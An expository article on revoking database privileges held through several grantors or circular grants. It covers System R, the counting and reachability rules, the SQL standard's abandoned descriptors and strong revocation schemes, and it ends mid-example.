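# Revoking privileges held through several grantors or circular grants

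## Owners, grantors and recursive revocation

Access control determines who may do what to which resource in a computer system. In many systems, the person who creates a resource, such as a database table, decides who else may use it and can also let those people pass the permission on. The permission can then go through a chain of users, often reaching people the creator has never dealt with. Revoking a permission is harder than granting it, because when someone in the middle of the chain loses it, the system has to determine what happens to everyone who got it through them. Some of those people may also have the permission from another source, and some may have received it from people they gave it to.

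Database researchers worked out rules for these cases in the 1970s. The same cases arise wherever users or programs, including AI agents, can grant authority to one another.

### A small example

Suppose O creates a table of employee records. O is the table's *owner*, meaning that O's authority over it does not come from a grant. A *privilege* is permission to do one kind of thing to the table, such as reading its rows or inserting new ones. O gives the read privilege to A and to B. Each of these acts is a *grant* from a grantor to a grantee. A *holder* of a privilege is a person or program that has it through at least one grant.

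A plain grant lets the grantee read the table and nothing more. O can also attach the *grant option*, which is the right to grant the privilege to others. Say that O attaches it for both A and B, and that A then uses it to grant the read privilege to C, again with the option. The system now has three grants on record:

| Grantor | Grantee | Privilege | Grant option |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | A | read | yes |
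| O | B | read | yes |
| A | C | read | yes |

The *grant graph* represents this table with a node for each principal (each user or program that can hold authority) and an arrow from grantor to grantee for each grant. Here the arrows are O → A, O → B and A → C. Each privilege has its own graph, since O might let A read the table without letting A insert into it.

C's permission comes from O through A. The chain O → A → C is a *grant path*, a chain of grants from the owner to a holder in which every grant before the last must carry the grant option. If O had given A the privilege without that option, the system would have refused A's grant to C. The last grant doesn't need the option, because C can read the table without being able to pass the privilege on.

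### Where the design comes from

Most of this machinery comes from System R, a research database that IBM built in San Jose in the 1970s and that, according to the *1995 SQL Reunion* site, introduced the query language SQL. In other databases of the time, either a central administrator or the creator of the data granted access. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, described a system with no central administrator in the usual sense. The creator of a table is at first "fully and solely authorized" to act on it, and other users gain access through grants from the creator or from people to whom the creator has given the grant option. Two decades later, Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, still described this model as the basis of authorization in commercial relational databases.

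System R distinguishes holding a privilege from being allowed to grant it, which matters when grants overlap. In one of Griffiths and Wade's examples, a table's creator grants read and insert to B and read alone to X, both with the grant option. B then grants read and insert to X without the option. X can now read and insert but can grant only read, because X's insert privilege came from B without the grant option. B may not know that X has the grant option for any privilege.

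If a grantor also names privileges they can't pass on, System R grants only the ones they can, rather than rejecting the whole command. Purdue University's lecture slides on the 1976 design, *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, give an example in which B has received read and insert privileges and then grants read and delete to X, who gets only read. If B had issued that command before receiving any privileges, X would have got nothing.

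### Why the record names the grantor

If the system only had to check whether C may read a table, it could store very little, because it wouldn't need to record who granted the privilege. Griffiths and Wade start from such a scheme, which has at most two rows for each user and table, one for the privileges the user can pass on and one for those the user can't.

Merging grants from different grantors makes revocation ambiguous. Suppose A and B have both granted C the read privilege, and the system has merged the grants into a single row, "C: read". If A then revokes the privilege, the system can't determine whether to clear the row, because the row doesn't record that B also made a grant. System R therefore stores a separate row for each combination of grantee, table and grantor, and a grantor can revoke only the grants they made.

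The design that Griffiths and Wade set out to extend used a different rule. In *Views, Authorization, and Locking in a Relational Data Base System* (Chamberlin, Gray and Traiger, 1974), revoking was a separate right, alongside the rights to insert, delete, update, destroy and grant. Anyone with revoke authority over a view (a stored query that users can treat as a table) could withdraw other people's access to it, and someone sharing a view could withhold that authority from the recipient. In the small example, this would let O give B the power to remove C, although A had granted C access. Under the 1976 rule, B cannot undo A's grant, but removing a holder with several grantors may take the cooperation of several people.

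PostgreSQL still applies the grantor-only rule. Its *REVOKE* manual page gives the example of a user A who grants a privilege with the grant option to B, who then grants it to C. A cannot revoke the privilege from C directly. Instead, A has to revoke B's grant option and specify that the revocation cascades to C.

PostgreSQL also shows what goes wrong without the grantor's name. Its users can be members of roles, which are named bundles of privileges. For a long time the database recorded each membership only once, so a second grant of the same membership overwrote the first, even if it came from a different grantor. A later change, *Make role grant system more consistent with other privileges*, made the database store grants from different grantors separately, so that each could be revoked without affecting the others. Before release 16, PostgreSQL also did not track which memberships depended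 on which, so a request to extend a revocation to dependent memberships had no effect.

### Revocation on a tree

In the three-grant example, every holder has exactly one grantor, so the graph is a tree with O at the root. If O revokes the grant to A, A loses the read privilege, and so does C, because C had it only from A. B keeps the privilege because O granted it directly and has not revoked that grant.

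In *recursive revocation*, which many authors call cascading revocation, the system removes the grant that the grantor named and then also removes later grants left without support. Griffiths and Wade give a short procedure for grants that form a tree, using a simplified system in which nobody may have more than one grant of the same table. The procedure deletes the record of the revoked grant, finds every grant of that table made by the person who has just lost it, and repeats the same steps for each. If C had gone on to grant the privilege to D and E, revoking O → A would delete that grant, then A → C, then C → D and C → E. The procedure would stop there because D and E have granted nothing.

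In the full system, the procedure has to follow views as well as grants. If C had defined a view on the employee table and granted someone else access to it, C would lose the view along with the table, and the other person would lose access to the view.

Recursion also has a practical purpose, because without it some privileges could not be revoked. Suppose the system removed A's privilege and left C's in place. O could not revoke the grant to C, because O did not make it, and A would no longer have the authority to revoke it, so nobody could take back C's privilege. Bertino and colleagues' model requires every recorded grant to be at the end of a chain of supporting grants that starts with the owner's authority. This guarantees that somebody can always revoke the grant.

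Still, recursive revocation doesn't always do what the revoker wants. Bertino and colleagues describe an employee who changes jobs, perhaps through a promotion. The employee should lose the old privileges, but coworkers who received access from that employee still need it for their work. Recursive revocation removes their access too, so someone must grant it again, and programs that relied on the lost privileges become invalid. They propose a second, non-cascading kind of revocation, in which the system rewrites the dependent grants as if the revoker had made them. If O removed A this way, the record would show O → B and O → C. C would notice no change, but O would appear as the grantor of something O never granted. They recognize that this obscures accountability and suggest either telling the revoker about the rewritten grants or logging who really made them.

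PostgreSQL's default is more restrictive. It rejects an attempt to revoke a privilege on which other users' grants depend unless the revoker adds the word CASCADE. The revoker can also take away the grant option alone. If O did this to A with CASCADE, A could still read the table but no longer share it, and C would lose access because C's grant depended on A's right to share.

### "As if never granted"

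The tree procedure is a recipe. Griffiths and Wade also give a definition of what any such recipe is supposed to achieve, and it applies to graphs of every shape. Write the history of grants of one privilege on one table, in the order in which they happened, as

$$G_1, \ldots, G_{i-1}, G_i, G_{i+1}, \ldots, G_n$$

and let a grantor now revoke $G_i$. The state of the authorization records afterwards must be identical to the state that the shorter history would have produced:

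$$G_1, \ldots, G_{i-1}, G_{i+1}, \ldots, G_n$$

In their words, the effect must be "as if $G_i$ had never occurred".

In the example, the grants in order are $G_1$ (O → A), $G_2$ (O → B) and $G_3$ (A → C). When O revokes $G_1$, we replay the history without it. O's grant to B works as before, but A's grant to C fails because A has not received the privilege. The replay ends with B as the only holder, which matches the result of cutting the branch. The recursion therefore follows from the definition.

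The replay is also the reason for the odd-looking decision to grant the overlap between what a command names and what the grantor holds, instead of rejecting a command that names too much. Suppose O gave A read and insert in two separate grants, A passed both to C in one command, and O then revoked insert. When the replay reaches A's command, A has only read. Granting the overlap leaves C with read, whereas rejecting the command would take read from C as well, although O never meant to touch it.

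Under the same definition, if O grants A the same privilege twice, one revocation removes both grants, according to the Purdue slides. O therefore doesn't have to track how many times it granted the privilege.

The definition covers only the authorization records. Revocation does not undo what a holder has already done with the privilege, so rows that C inserted stay in the table. Griffiths and Wade also say that they do not try to stop an authorized user from copying data to somewhere unauthorized people can read it. Revocation does not always take effect immediately, either. System R checks a user's authority over a table once per transaction (a group of commands that the database treats as a unit) and stores the result, so a revocation that arrives after the check does not affect that user until the transaction ends.

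### Two graphs that are not trees

Nothing in System R limits a holder to one grantor. Go back to the three grants, and let B grant the read privilege to C as well:

- O → A, O → B, A → C, B → C

O withdraws the grant to A, and the recursion removes A's grant to C, but B's grant to C is still on record. Griffiths and Wade's general rule is that someone who loses one grant keeps the privilege if they also have it from an "independent source". B seems to qualify, having never received anything from A, but B's authority comes from O, who is revoking. Does C keep the privilege? Would the answer change if B had received the privilege from A instead of O? And if C has meanwhile granted it to D, did that grant depend on A's grant to C or on B's?

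Now drop B's grant to C, and let C grant the privilege back to A:

- O → A, O → B, A → C, C → A

It is odd for C to grant the privilege to A, who can already read the table, but C has the grant option and may grant to anyone. A now has two grantors, O and C. When O revokes its grant to A, one grant to A remains, just as one grant to C remained in the case with B. A system that checked only the holder's own grants could not distinguish the two cases. But A's remaining grant comes from C, who has the privilege only from A, and neither of them now holds a grant from O. The question is whether A and C should still be able to read O's table.

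## The reachability rule and why circular grants fail it

Whether A and C keep their access depends on what the system accepts as support for a grant. The two main rules for this give the same result whenever the grants form a tree.

Under the *counting rule*, a holder keeps a privilege after a revocation as long as another grant of it to that holder remains. If none remains, the holder loses the privilege, and the system recursively applies the same test to everyone who received it from that holder. Likewise, a holder keeps the grant option as long as one remaining grant carries it. If the holder loses the option, the system also revokes the grants the holder made with it. At each step, the system checks only the grants made directly to the holder.

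Under the *reachability rule*, a holder keeps the privilege only if a grant path from the owner remains. The course slides *SQL Authorization* present this as the fundamental rule for privileges in SQL. After each revocation, the system checks every holder for such a path and removes the privilege from anyone who has none.

### A circle of two

Take the smallest circle that involves two people. O grants the read privilege to B, B grants it to C, and C grants it back to B, each time with the grant option:

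- O → B, B → C, C → B

O then revokes the grant to B. Under the counting rule, the system deletes O → B and looks for other grants to B. It finds C → B, which carries the option, so B keeps both the privilege and the right to share it. B's grant to C therefore stands, and the procedure stops after deleting one row.

None of O's grants remain, yet B and C can both read O's table. They form an *orphaned cycle*, a group of holders whose grants support each other although no path of grants from the owner reaches them. O can't break the cycle because B and C made the two remaining grants. If O granted the privilege to B again and then revoked it, the result would be the same. Either B or C could end the cycle by revoking their own grant, but they have no reason to if they want to keep their access.

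Under the reachability rule, B and C both lose the privilege, because every grant path has to start with a grant from O and no such grant is left. Replaying the history without O's grant gives the same result, since neither B nor C would have had the privilege to pass on.

Griffiths and Wade rejected the counting rule for this reason. An algorithm that skips recursive revocation whenever the user has another grant of the same right, they write, "does not detect cycles". The correct algorithm has the same effect as tracing the chains of grants back to the table's creator, although System R compares timestamps instead of following the chains. Griffiths and Wade attribute circular grants to collusion, but people can also create them by accident, for instance if C gives access to everyone on a team list and B is on the list.

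An orphaned cycle can also preserve access for people outside it. If C had granted the privilege to D, and D to E, the counting rule would leave all four with access. Any of them with the grant option could then grant the privilege to more people, so the number of readers could grow even after O had revoked O's only grant.

A single user can form a circle. Suppose O grants B the privilege with the grant option, and B then grants the privilege to B. When O revokes its grant, B's own grant remains, so B keeps the privilege under the counting rule. B can do the same thing less conspicuously by granting the privilege to PUBLIC, a keyword that in System R covers all users, including B.

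Looking back a fixed number of steps cannot fix the counting rule, because a long enough circle will always supply that many different grantors. For example, ignoring grants from a holder to itself still misses a circle of two, and a patch for pairs would miss a circle of three.

Even under the counting rule, a circle of grants can support itself only if every grant in it carries the grant option. Suppose C had granted the privilege back to B without the option. After O's revocation, B would still hold the privilege but not the option, so the system would delete B → C. C would then have no grant, so the system would delete C → B, and both would lose the privilege.

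For the same reason, the grant diagrams in *SQL Authorization* have separate nodes for holding a privilege and being able to grant it. In the slides' example, the owner grants a privilege to B with the grant option, B grants it to C with the grant option, and the owner also grants it to C without the option. When the owner revokes the grant to B, C can still use the privilege but can no longer grant it. B and C would both have lost the grant option even if C had granted the privilege back to B.

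### Two fixed points

After either rule has run, every remaining grant has *support*, meaning that its grantor either is the owner or holds a remaining grant that carries the option. But more than one set of grants can satisfy this condition.

In the circle of two, let $n(B)$ and $n(C)$ be the number of supported grants to B and to C after O's revocation. B's only grant comes from C, so $n(B)$ is 1 if $n(C) > 0$ and 0 otherwise. Likewise, $n(C)$ is 1 if $n(B) > 0$ and 0 otherwise. Both equations hold if the two numbers are both 0 or both 1. *A Unified Theory of Garbage Collection* (Bacon, Cheng and Rajan, 2004) uses the same two-node example for objects in computer memory that point to each other.

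For the general case, let $G$ be the set of grants of one privilege that remain once the system has deleted the revoked grant. For any set $S$ of grants from $G$, define

$$F(S) = \{\, g \in G : \text{grantor}(g) = O, \text{ or some } h \in S \text{ carries the option and } \text{grantee}(h) = \text{grantor}(g) \,\}$$

So $F(S)$ contains every grant that would have support if the grants in $S$ were the valid ones. Adding grants to $S$ never removes any from $F(S)$. A set $S$ is *self-supporting* if every grant in $S$ is also in $F(S)$, and a *fixed point* if $S = F(S)$.

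The system starts with all of $G$ and deletes unsupported grants until none remain. The result, $\nu$, is the largest self-supporting set, whatever the order of deletion. If the system deleted any grants from a self-supporting set $T$, the first one deleted would still have had its support, because that support is also in $T$. But the system deletes only unsupported grants, so all of $T$ survives. Therefore $\nu$ contains every self-supporting set, and since it is itself self-supporting, it is the largest.

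$\nu$ is also a fixed point. Since $\nu \subseteq F(\nu)$, applying $F$ to both sides gives $F(\nu) \subseteq F(F(\nu))$. So $F(\nu)$ is self-supporting and lies inside $\nu$, which means the two sets are equal. Every other fixed point is also self-supporting and lies inside $\nu$, so $\nu$ is the *greatest fixed point*. If every grant had support before the revocation, the counting rule produces this set, because it deletes a grant only when the grantor has no remaining grant with the option.

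**Building from the bottom.** This construction starts with no grants. $F(\emptyset)$ contains the grants that O made. Applying $F$ again adds the grants made by anyone to whom O gave the option, and after $k$ rounds the set contains exactly those grants that end a grant path of at most $k$ grants. Since $G$ is finite, the set eventually stops growing, and we call the result $\mu$. Any fixed point $S$ contains $\emptyset$, so it also contains $F(\emptyset)$, $F(F(\emptyset))$ and so on, and eventually all of $\mu$. So $\mu$ is the *least fixed point*, and the reachability rule keeps the grants in $\mu$.

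In the circle of two, $G$ contains B → C and C → B. O made neither grant, so $F(\emptyset)$ is empty, and therefore $\mu$ is empty too. Each grant supports the other, so $F(G) = G$ and $\nu$ contains both grants.

Since $\mu$ is always contained in $\nu$, the counting rule never removes a grant that the reachability rule would keep. Its only errors are leaving people with access they should have lost.

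An orphaned cycle is a closed chain of one or more grants in $G$, each with the grant option, none of which lies on a grant path from O. We claim that $\mu \neq \nu$ exactly when $G$ contains an orphaned cycle.

Suppose first that there is a cycle of grants, none of which is on a grant path from O. Each grant in the cycle has support from the grant before it, so the cycle is self-supporting and lies inside $\nu$. But $\mu$ contains only grants on paths from O, so it contains none of the cycle's grants, and $\mu$ and $\nu$ differ.

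Now suppose the sets differ, and pick a grant $g_0$ that is in $\nu$ but not in $\mu$. O did not make it, since all of O's grants are in $\mu$, so its support must come from some grant $g_1$ in $\nu$ that carries the option. This $g_1$ can't be in $\mu$ either, because then $g_0$ would have support from $\mu$ and would belong to it. The same argument applied to $g_1$ yields a $g_2$, then a $g_3$, and so on without end. But $G$ is finite, so some grant must appear twice. The grants from one appearance to the next form an orphaned cycle, since they make a closed chain, all carry the option, and none is in $\mu$.

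The counting rule is therefore exact on any graph without cycles, even if holders have several grantors. A system that refuses circular grants can use it safely. A graph with cycles may also have fixed points between the two extremes. Two separate orphaned circles give four fixed points in total, because each circle can be included or excluded independently of the other, and the support condition gives no basis for choosing among them.

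### Searching outward from the owner

The reachability rule seems to call for a separate search for each holder, working back towards the owner. One search in the other direction does the whole job:

1. Delete the revoked grant.
2. Mark O and put O on a list of principals to process.
3. Take a principal off the list and go through the grants that this principal made. If a grant carries the option and its grantee has no mark yet, mark the grantee and add them to the list.
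4. Repeat step 3 until the list is empty.
5. Delete every grant whose grantor has no mark. Anyone with a grant left keeps the privilege.

A mark means the search reached someone *with the grant option*. A person with only a plain grant from O gets no mark but keeps the privilege, because O is marked.

Take a slightly larger graph in which every grant carries the option:

- O → A, O → B, A → C, C → A, C → D, B → D

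O revokes the grant to A. The search starts at O and marks B, then marks D through B's grant. D has granted nothing, so the search ends. A and C are unmarked, so the system deletes the three grants they made, and both lose the privilege. D loses the grant from C but keeps the privilege through B's grant. The counting rule would have deleted only O → A, leaving the circle of A and C in place and D with two grants.

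Each principal goes on the list at most once, and the system looks at each grant at most twice, once during the search and once in step 5. With $n$ principals and $m$ grants, the running time is $O(n + m)$ if the system can look up grants by grantor. This is more work than under the counting rule, where revoking one of a holder's two grants takes a single check, however large the graph is.

The system can sometimes skip or shorten the search. If the revoked grant did not include the grant option, nobody else's privilege depended on it, so no search is necessary. Otherwise, only people downstream of the revokee can lose anything. The system can mark all of them, unmark those who have a grant with the grant option from someone outside the group, and continue the search from the people it has unmarked. In the worst case, nearly everyone is downstream and this method saves no work.

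### Garbage collection and truth maintenance

Programming languages face the same problem with memory. A garbage collector frees objects that a program can no longer reach from its variables. Reference counting counts the pointers to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. Tracing follows pointers outward from the variables and frees whatever it hasn't reached. Bacon and colleagues show that tracing computes the least fixed point of an equation for the counts, that reference counting computes the greatest, and that the difference between them is cyclic garbage. A collector that relies on counting therefore needs a second method for cycles, such as an occasional trace.

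The comparison also shows how much anyone could speed up the search. In *Pathological Cases for a Class of Reachability-Based Garbage Collectors*, Sotoudeh (2025) studied collectors that observe a program adding and removing pointers and have to list the objects it can no longer reach. Sotoudeh proved that for every such collector, some program forces either a pause during one operation or a delay before the collector frees an object that grows faster than the logarithm of the problem's size. If every grant carries the option, then granting, revoking and listing the people who have lost access correspond to adding pointers, removing pointers and listing unreachable objects. The limit should therefore apply to revocation too, so no procedure can be both fast and immediate in every case. Sotoudeh also proved that extending reference counting to handle cycles causes such pauses or delays even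 for programs that never create a cycle.

These are worst cases, and a single pass over a table of a few thousand grants takes very little time on a modern computer. Repeated passes are more of a concern. In one of Sotoudeh's demonstrations, a program close to its memory limit triggered a full search nearly every time it needed space, and it ran 70 times slower than a version that freed memory by hand. An administrator who revokes a thousand grants one at a time could cause a similar slowdown. It is better to delete all thousand and then search once, which gives the same result because deleting grants never creates a new path.

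The analogy fails on security because an unreachable holder can keep reading the table and, with the grant option, give others access, while an unreachable object only takes up space until the garbage collector finds it. A collector can reasonably delay its search to avoid a pause, but delaying the search during a revocation lets that access continue.

Truth maintenance systems, which record why a reasoning program holds each of its beliefs, also have to handle circular justifications. Suppose a program concludes from a weather report that it rained, and from the rain that the road is wet, but also has a rule that a wet road is evidence of rain. If someone then withdraws the weather report, the two conclusions could still justify each other. These systems therefore require *well-founded support*, a line of justification that starts from premises and never passes through the belief it is meant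 to justify. This is the reachability rule applied to beliefs, except that a justification can require several beliefs at once, whereas a grant needs only one supporting grant. Privileges on views are closer to beliefs in this respect, because someone who defines a view on two tables needs the privilege on both.

### "Abandoned" privileges in the SQL standard

The SQL standard adopts the reachability rule. The revoke clause in the July 1992 draft of ISO/IEC's *Database Language SQL* states the rule in terms of *privilege descriptors*. Each descriptor records one grant's grantor, grantee, action and object, and whether the grantee can pass the privilege on. An owner's authority also has a descriptor, with the special value `_SYSTEM` as its grantor.

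A descriptor D is *directly dependent* on a descriptor P if P could have authorized the grant that D records. For ordinary grants, the 1999 edition, ISO/IEC (1999), requires that P carry the grant option and that both descriptors concern the same action on the same object. P's grantee must also be D's grantor, PUBLIC, or, if D's grantor is a role, a role granted to it.

The 1992 text builds a graph with the descriptors as nodes and an arrow from P to D wherever D directly depends on P. An *independent node* is one with no incoming arrows; the term doesn't refer to whether grantors are independent of each other. The descriptors that a REVOKE command names are *identified*. For an ordinary revocation, a descriptor is *abandoned* if it is not an independent node and every path to it from an independent node goes through an identified descriptor. The full definition also covers "modified" descriptors,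 which survive without their grant option. These matter mainly for views that draw on several tables, and the circle of two produces no modified descriptors.

These are the descriptors for the circle of two:

| Descriptor | Grantor | Grantee | Directly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | `_SYSTEM` | O | nothing |
| P1 | O | B | P0 |
| P2 | B | C | P1, P3 |
| P3 | C | B | P2 |

O's command identifies P1. The only independent node is P0, and every path from P0 to P2 or P3 goes through P1, so P2 and P3 are abandoned. The system destroys them together with P1 if the command specifies CASCADE, but rejects the command if it specifies RESTRICT, because the standard does not allow a restricted revocation to leave abandoned descriptors.

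A circle of grants cannot support itself because paths must start at an independent node. Every descriptor in a circle has an incoming arrow from another member, so none of them can be a starting point. A self-grant with the option directly depends on itself, so it has an incoming arrow too.

For a command that revokes only the grant option, the draft's definition excludes paths through modified descriptors but doesn't mention identified ones. Under a literal reading, O could remove B's grant option with CASCADE and B's grant to C would survive, because the path through P1 would still count. This looks like a drafting mistake. Without CASCADE, the same command fails if ordinary grants like B's still depend on the identified descriptor.

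Product manuals sometimes describe the rule in ways that would let circular grants survive. Fujitsu's *Revoking privileges with the SQL statement REVOKE*, a page from the SESAM/SQL database manual, uses the standard's word "abandoned" but defines it locally. A privilege is abandoned if it still exists but its grantor no longer has the privilege, or if it derives from an abandoned privilege. In the circle of two, B still has the privilege from C, and C still has it from B. Neither grant meets this definition, so an implementation that followed it literally would keep both. In Mimer's *REVOKE ACCESS PRIVILEGE*, recursive revocation begins when a user loses the "last instance" of a privilege with the grant option. Under this counting rule, B would still have an instance from C.

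Descriptions in manuals are often simplified, so either product may handle circular grants correctly despite the wording. Running three GRANT commands and one REVOKE would show whether a database does, provided it accepts the third grant.

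## When a second grantor counts as independent

The reachability rule deals with circles, but people can still dispute whether a holder with a remaining grant path should keep the privilege. Take again the graph in which C has the privilege from both A and B:

- O → A, O → B, A → C, B → C

When O revokes the grant to A, the path O → B → C remains, so C keeps the privilege under the reachability rule. But Griffiths and Wade require an independent source. B is independent of the grant that O revoked, though it still depends on O for its own privilege. Researchers have built revocation rules on both readings of "independent", and these rules give different results.

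### Why the holder should keep the privilege

The case for letting C keep access depends on three claims: people who grant a privilege act on their own authority, people who revoke one withdraw only what they granted themselves, and the holder's other grant path does not depend on the grant being revoked. If all three are true, B made a separate decision to give C access, and O has done nothing to reverse it.

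Whether B acts on B's own authority depends on the kind of delegation. *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes* (Aucher, Barker and colleagues) distinguishes giving someone a new privilege from letting them act by proxy. A new privilege belongs to the recipient and can outlast the delegator's. In the paper's logic, an owner creates one by making the recipient another source of authority, in effect a second owner. A proxy only exercises the delegator's privilege. Database grants fall in between. B decides whom to grant the privilege to without asking O, and the record names B as the grantor, but if O revokes the only grant B has received, B's grants to others end too.

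So B can claim to act independently of A, but would find it harder to claim independence from O. Rosenthal and Sciore, in *Extending SQL's Grant Operation to Limit Privileges*, show why independence from A matters. They imagine that the head of every United Nations delegation has the privilege to vote, with the grant option. If each head could restrict the others, one delegation could stop the rest from voting. They conclude that a user should be able to limit only those grants that descend from the user's own.

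Many systems let revokers withdraw only their own grants. In *Vouchsafe* (2026), a design for checking identity and trust offline, a revocation token retracts one specific earlier statement by the token's issuer and doesn't affect anyone else's statements. The Vertica database applies the same rule to privileges. According to Vertica's *Privilege ownership chains*, a user who received a privilege from several grantors loses it completely only when every original grantor has revoked it. The only exception is that a superuser and an object's owner can revoke each other's grants on that object.

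Taken literally, though, the claim is false for any system with recursive revocation, including Vertica, because a revocation there can also remove grants that other people made. Revokers leave alone only those grants by other people that don't depend on their own, so the argument depends on what counts as dependence.

A revoker may also want to end a user's access entirely, not just withdraw one grant. If A discovers that C has been selling salary data, A wants C to lose access, but under Vertica's rule B's grant would let C keep it. A would have to find out about B's grant and persuade B to revoke it too.

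### Avoiding the grant or avoiding the revoker

Suppose A revokes a grant to X. The system could apply the reachability rule and check whether X still has a grant path that doesn't use the revoked grant. It could instead check whether X has a grant path that doesn't include A at all.

Griffiths and Wade use both tests without distinguishing them. In their prose, X keeps the privilege if there is a path back to the table's creator "which does not pass through the revoker". But their formal definition requires only a path that avoids the grant. A graph with four grants, all with the grant option, is enough to separate the tests:

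- O → A, A → X, A → C, C → X

A revokes its grant to X. If we replay the history without that grant, O grants to A, A grants to C and C grants to X. All three grants succeed, so X keeps the privilege. The algorithm gives the same result. It deletes the row for A's grant to X, then looks for grants made *by* X that have lost their support. C's grant to X is not one of these, so it stays. Under the prose test, X should lose the privilege, because the only remaining path, O → A → C → X, goes through A.

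The prose appears in an explanation of circular grants, where the two tests agree, so Griffiths and Wade may not have noticed the difference. These are the results for X on some small graphs:

| Grants | Revocation | Path must avoid the revoked grant | Path must avoid the revoker |
|---|---|---|---|
| O → A, O → B, A → X, B → X | A revokes X | X keeps it | X keeps it |
| O → A, A → X, A → C, C → X | A revokes X | X keeps it | X loses it |
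| O → X, O → B, B → X | O revokes X | X keeps it | X loses it |
| O → A, A → X, X → C, C → X | A revokes X | X loses it | X loses it |

Requiring a path that avoids the revoker, A, is stricter than requiring one that avoids only the revoked grant. The revoked grant starts at A, so any path that avoids A also avoids that grant. The two tests give different results only when every remaining path to X passes through A and leaves by another of A's grants, such as A → C.

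A can therefore remove X even under the more lenient test by revoking C's grant option, which makes C's grant to X fall. But every other grant that C made using A's authority will also fall, which is a serious drawback if A objects only to X.

Neither test is right in every case, because the same four grants on record can call for different results depending on the reason for the revocation. Suppose A manages a department and C leads one of its teams. A might revoke a direct grant to X only because C has already given X access and the duplicate is untidy. Removing C's grant as well would then be a mistake. But if A revokes because X has misused the data, A will expect people whose authority comes from A to stop giving X access.

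### When the owner revokes

Every grant path starts at the owner, O. If a second grantor counts as independent only when their grant path avoids the revoker, then no grantor is independent of O. O can therefore revoke the privilege from any direct grantee, no matter how many other people have granted it to them.

One of Griffiths and Wade's own examples may conflict with this. A grants X the read, insert and update privileges on a table, and B grants X read and update. A then revokes insert and update. X keeps read, which A did not revoke, and also keeps update because of B's grant. Griffiths and Wade don't say who created the table, but in some of their other examples A did. If A also created this one, B's authority must come from A, and X would have lost update under the prose test.

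The system must also limit whose privileges it tests. If O revoked one grant and the system then tested every holder for a path that avoids O, everyone would fail, including people unconnected to the revoked grant.

One solution is to ignore dependence on the owner, O. Everybody depends on O, so B's dependence on O is no evidence about B's decision to grant C access. But O has a better claim than anyone to overrule B. It seems reasonable to let O do so, but only when O explicitly chooses to, rather than as a side effect of every revocation.

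### Strong revocation

In 2001, Hagström and colleagues published a classification of revocations that gives revokers this choice. A *weak* revocation leaves other people's grants to the target in place, while a *strong* one also removes those made by anyone who depends on the revoker. Hagström and colleagues based the classification on rules that database systems already used, and Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues formalized it in *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (2014).

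The revoker also chooses between a *local* revocation, which affects only the target, and a *global* one, which also affects people downstream. The revoker can either *delete* the grant or issue a *negative authorization*, a recorded denial that blocks the grant without erasing it. These choices give eight combinations. The weak global delete has the same effect as the reachability rule.

The formal definition of independence uses a path that avoids the revoker. C's right to grant is independent of A if there is a chain of principals $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ such that

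$$p_1 = O, \qquad p_n = C, \qquad p_k \neq A \ \text{ for every } k,$$

where each $p_k$ has granted the privilege to $p_{k+1}$ with the grant option and no denial blocks any of these grants. Without denials, a system can check this with one search outward from O that skips A. Nobody is independent of O, since $p_1 = O$, and A is not independent of A.

Suppose A performs a strong local delete on X in the four-grant example. The system takes these steps:

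1. Delete A → X.
2. Delete every other grant to X whose grantor is not independent of A. This removes C → X.
3. If X has now lost the right to grant, delete the grants that X made.
4. Reissue each of those grants with A as the grantor.

A strong global delete reissues nothing. The system deletes the grants of everyone who has lost the right to grant and extends step 2 to people downstream. The 2014 wording applies this step only to people who have lost their own right to grant. Taken literally, this wording would spare C's grant to X, because X still has the right through C. That would defeat the purpose of a strong revocation, so losing a single grant must be enough to trigger the step.

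Under that reading, O can remove C from the graph at the start of this section. If O performs a strong global delete on A, the system deletes A → C and then B → C, because B depends on O. C loses the privilege, but B keeps both the privilege and the grant option, so B could immediately grant C the privilege again.

Independence must also cover the right to grant, not just the privilege. Suppose O lets C read a table without the grant option, A grants C the same privilege with the option, and C then lets X read the table. C can read it whatever A does, but could not have given X access without A. Under the 2014 definition, C is not independent of A, because the chain from O to C must carry the option and O's direct grant does not. Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum (2019), in *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"*, instead test independence for the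 permission that a grant conveys. C's grant to X conveys only reading, which C has directly from O. Read literally, this version makes C independent, so X would keep access after a strong revocation by A.

### Problems with strong deletes

Cramer and Casini report a stranger result in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*. Suppose O has granted a privilege to both B and C. B is about to grant it to C as well, and O is about to perform a strong global delete on B. If O acts first, C is unaffected. If B acts first, O's delete also removes B's grant to C. The system then checks the other grants C has received and deletes O's too, because O does not count as independent of itself. C loses access only because B gave it an extra grant. A weak revocation would leave C's access intact in either order. Only O has granted anything to B, so O has no other grantor to overrule, and the strong and weak versions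 should have the same effect.

The effect of a strong delete can also last after its issuer loses the authority to make it. In another of Cramer and Casini's examples, one user gives B access and gives C the right to perform strong revocations. C removes B's access. The first user then decides that C can't be trusted with this right and takes it away, but B remains locked out until someone grants the privilege again. Cramer and Casini therefore replace strong deletes with denials, which stop having effect when their issuer loses the authority to make them. A denial can also be *resilient*, which means it blocks later grants as well as existing ones. This would stop B from granting C the privilege again.

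C's revocation in that example is more powerful than the kind defined above, because B's grantor does not depend on C. Cramer and Casini call a revocation "strong" only if it overrides every other grantor, and they require a separate right to perform one. They call the older kind "predecessor-takes-precedence", since it lets people overrule only those who come after them in a chain of grants.

This separate right can also create circles. If O gives it to both A and B, each can use it to take the right from the other. If both do, A's denial counts only if A still has the right, which requires that B's denial not count, and vice versa. As with an orphaned cycle, the records are consistent with either of them winning. Cramer and Casini cautiously treat an undecided grant as inactive, so neither A nor B has the right until someone resolves the conflict. *Distributed Autoepistemic Logic* (2023)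 contains an equivalent model of delegation and resilient revocation, built in a general logic for combining statements from different principals.

A grantor's power to overrule others can come from outside the grant graph. Abassi and Guemara El Fatmi (2013), in *Delegation Management Modeling in a Security Policy based Environment*, rank grantors in a hierarchy and let higher grantors dominate lower ones. A senior manager could then cancel a junior colleague's grant even if the colleague's authority came from someone else. This may suit a company with a clear chain of command, but somebody has to keep the ranking up to date, and it wouldn't help among equals such as the United Nations delegations.

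### When two people object

Independence from each revoker separately is not always enough. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, give an example with this shape:

- O → A, O → B, A → C, B → C, C → X

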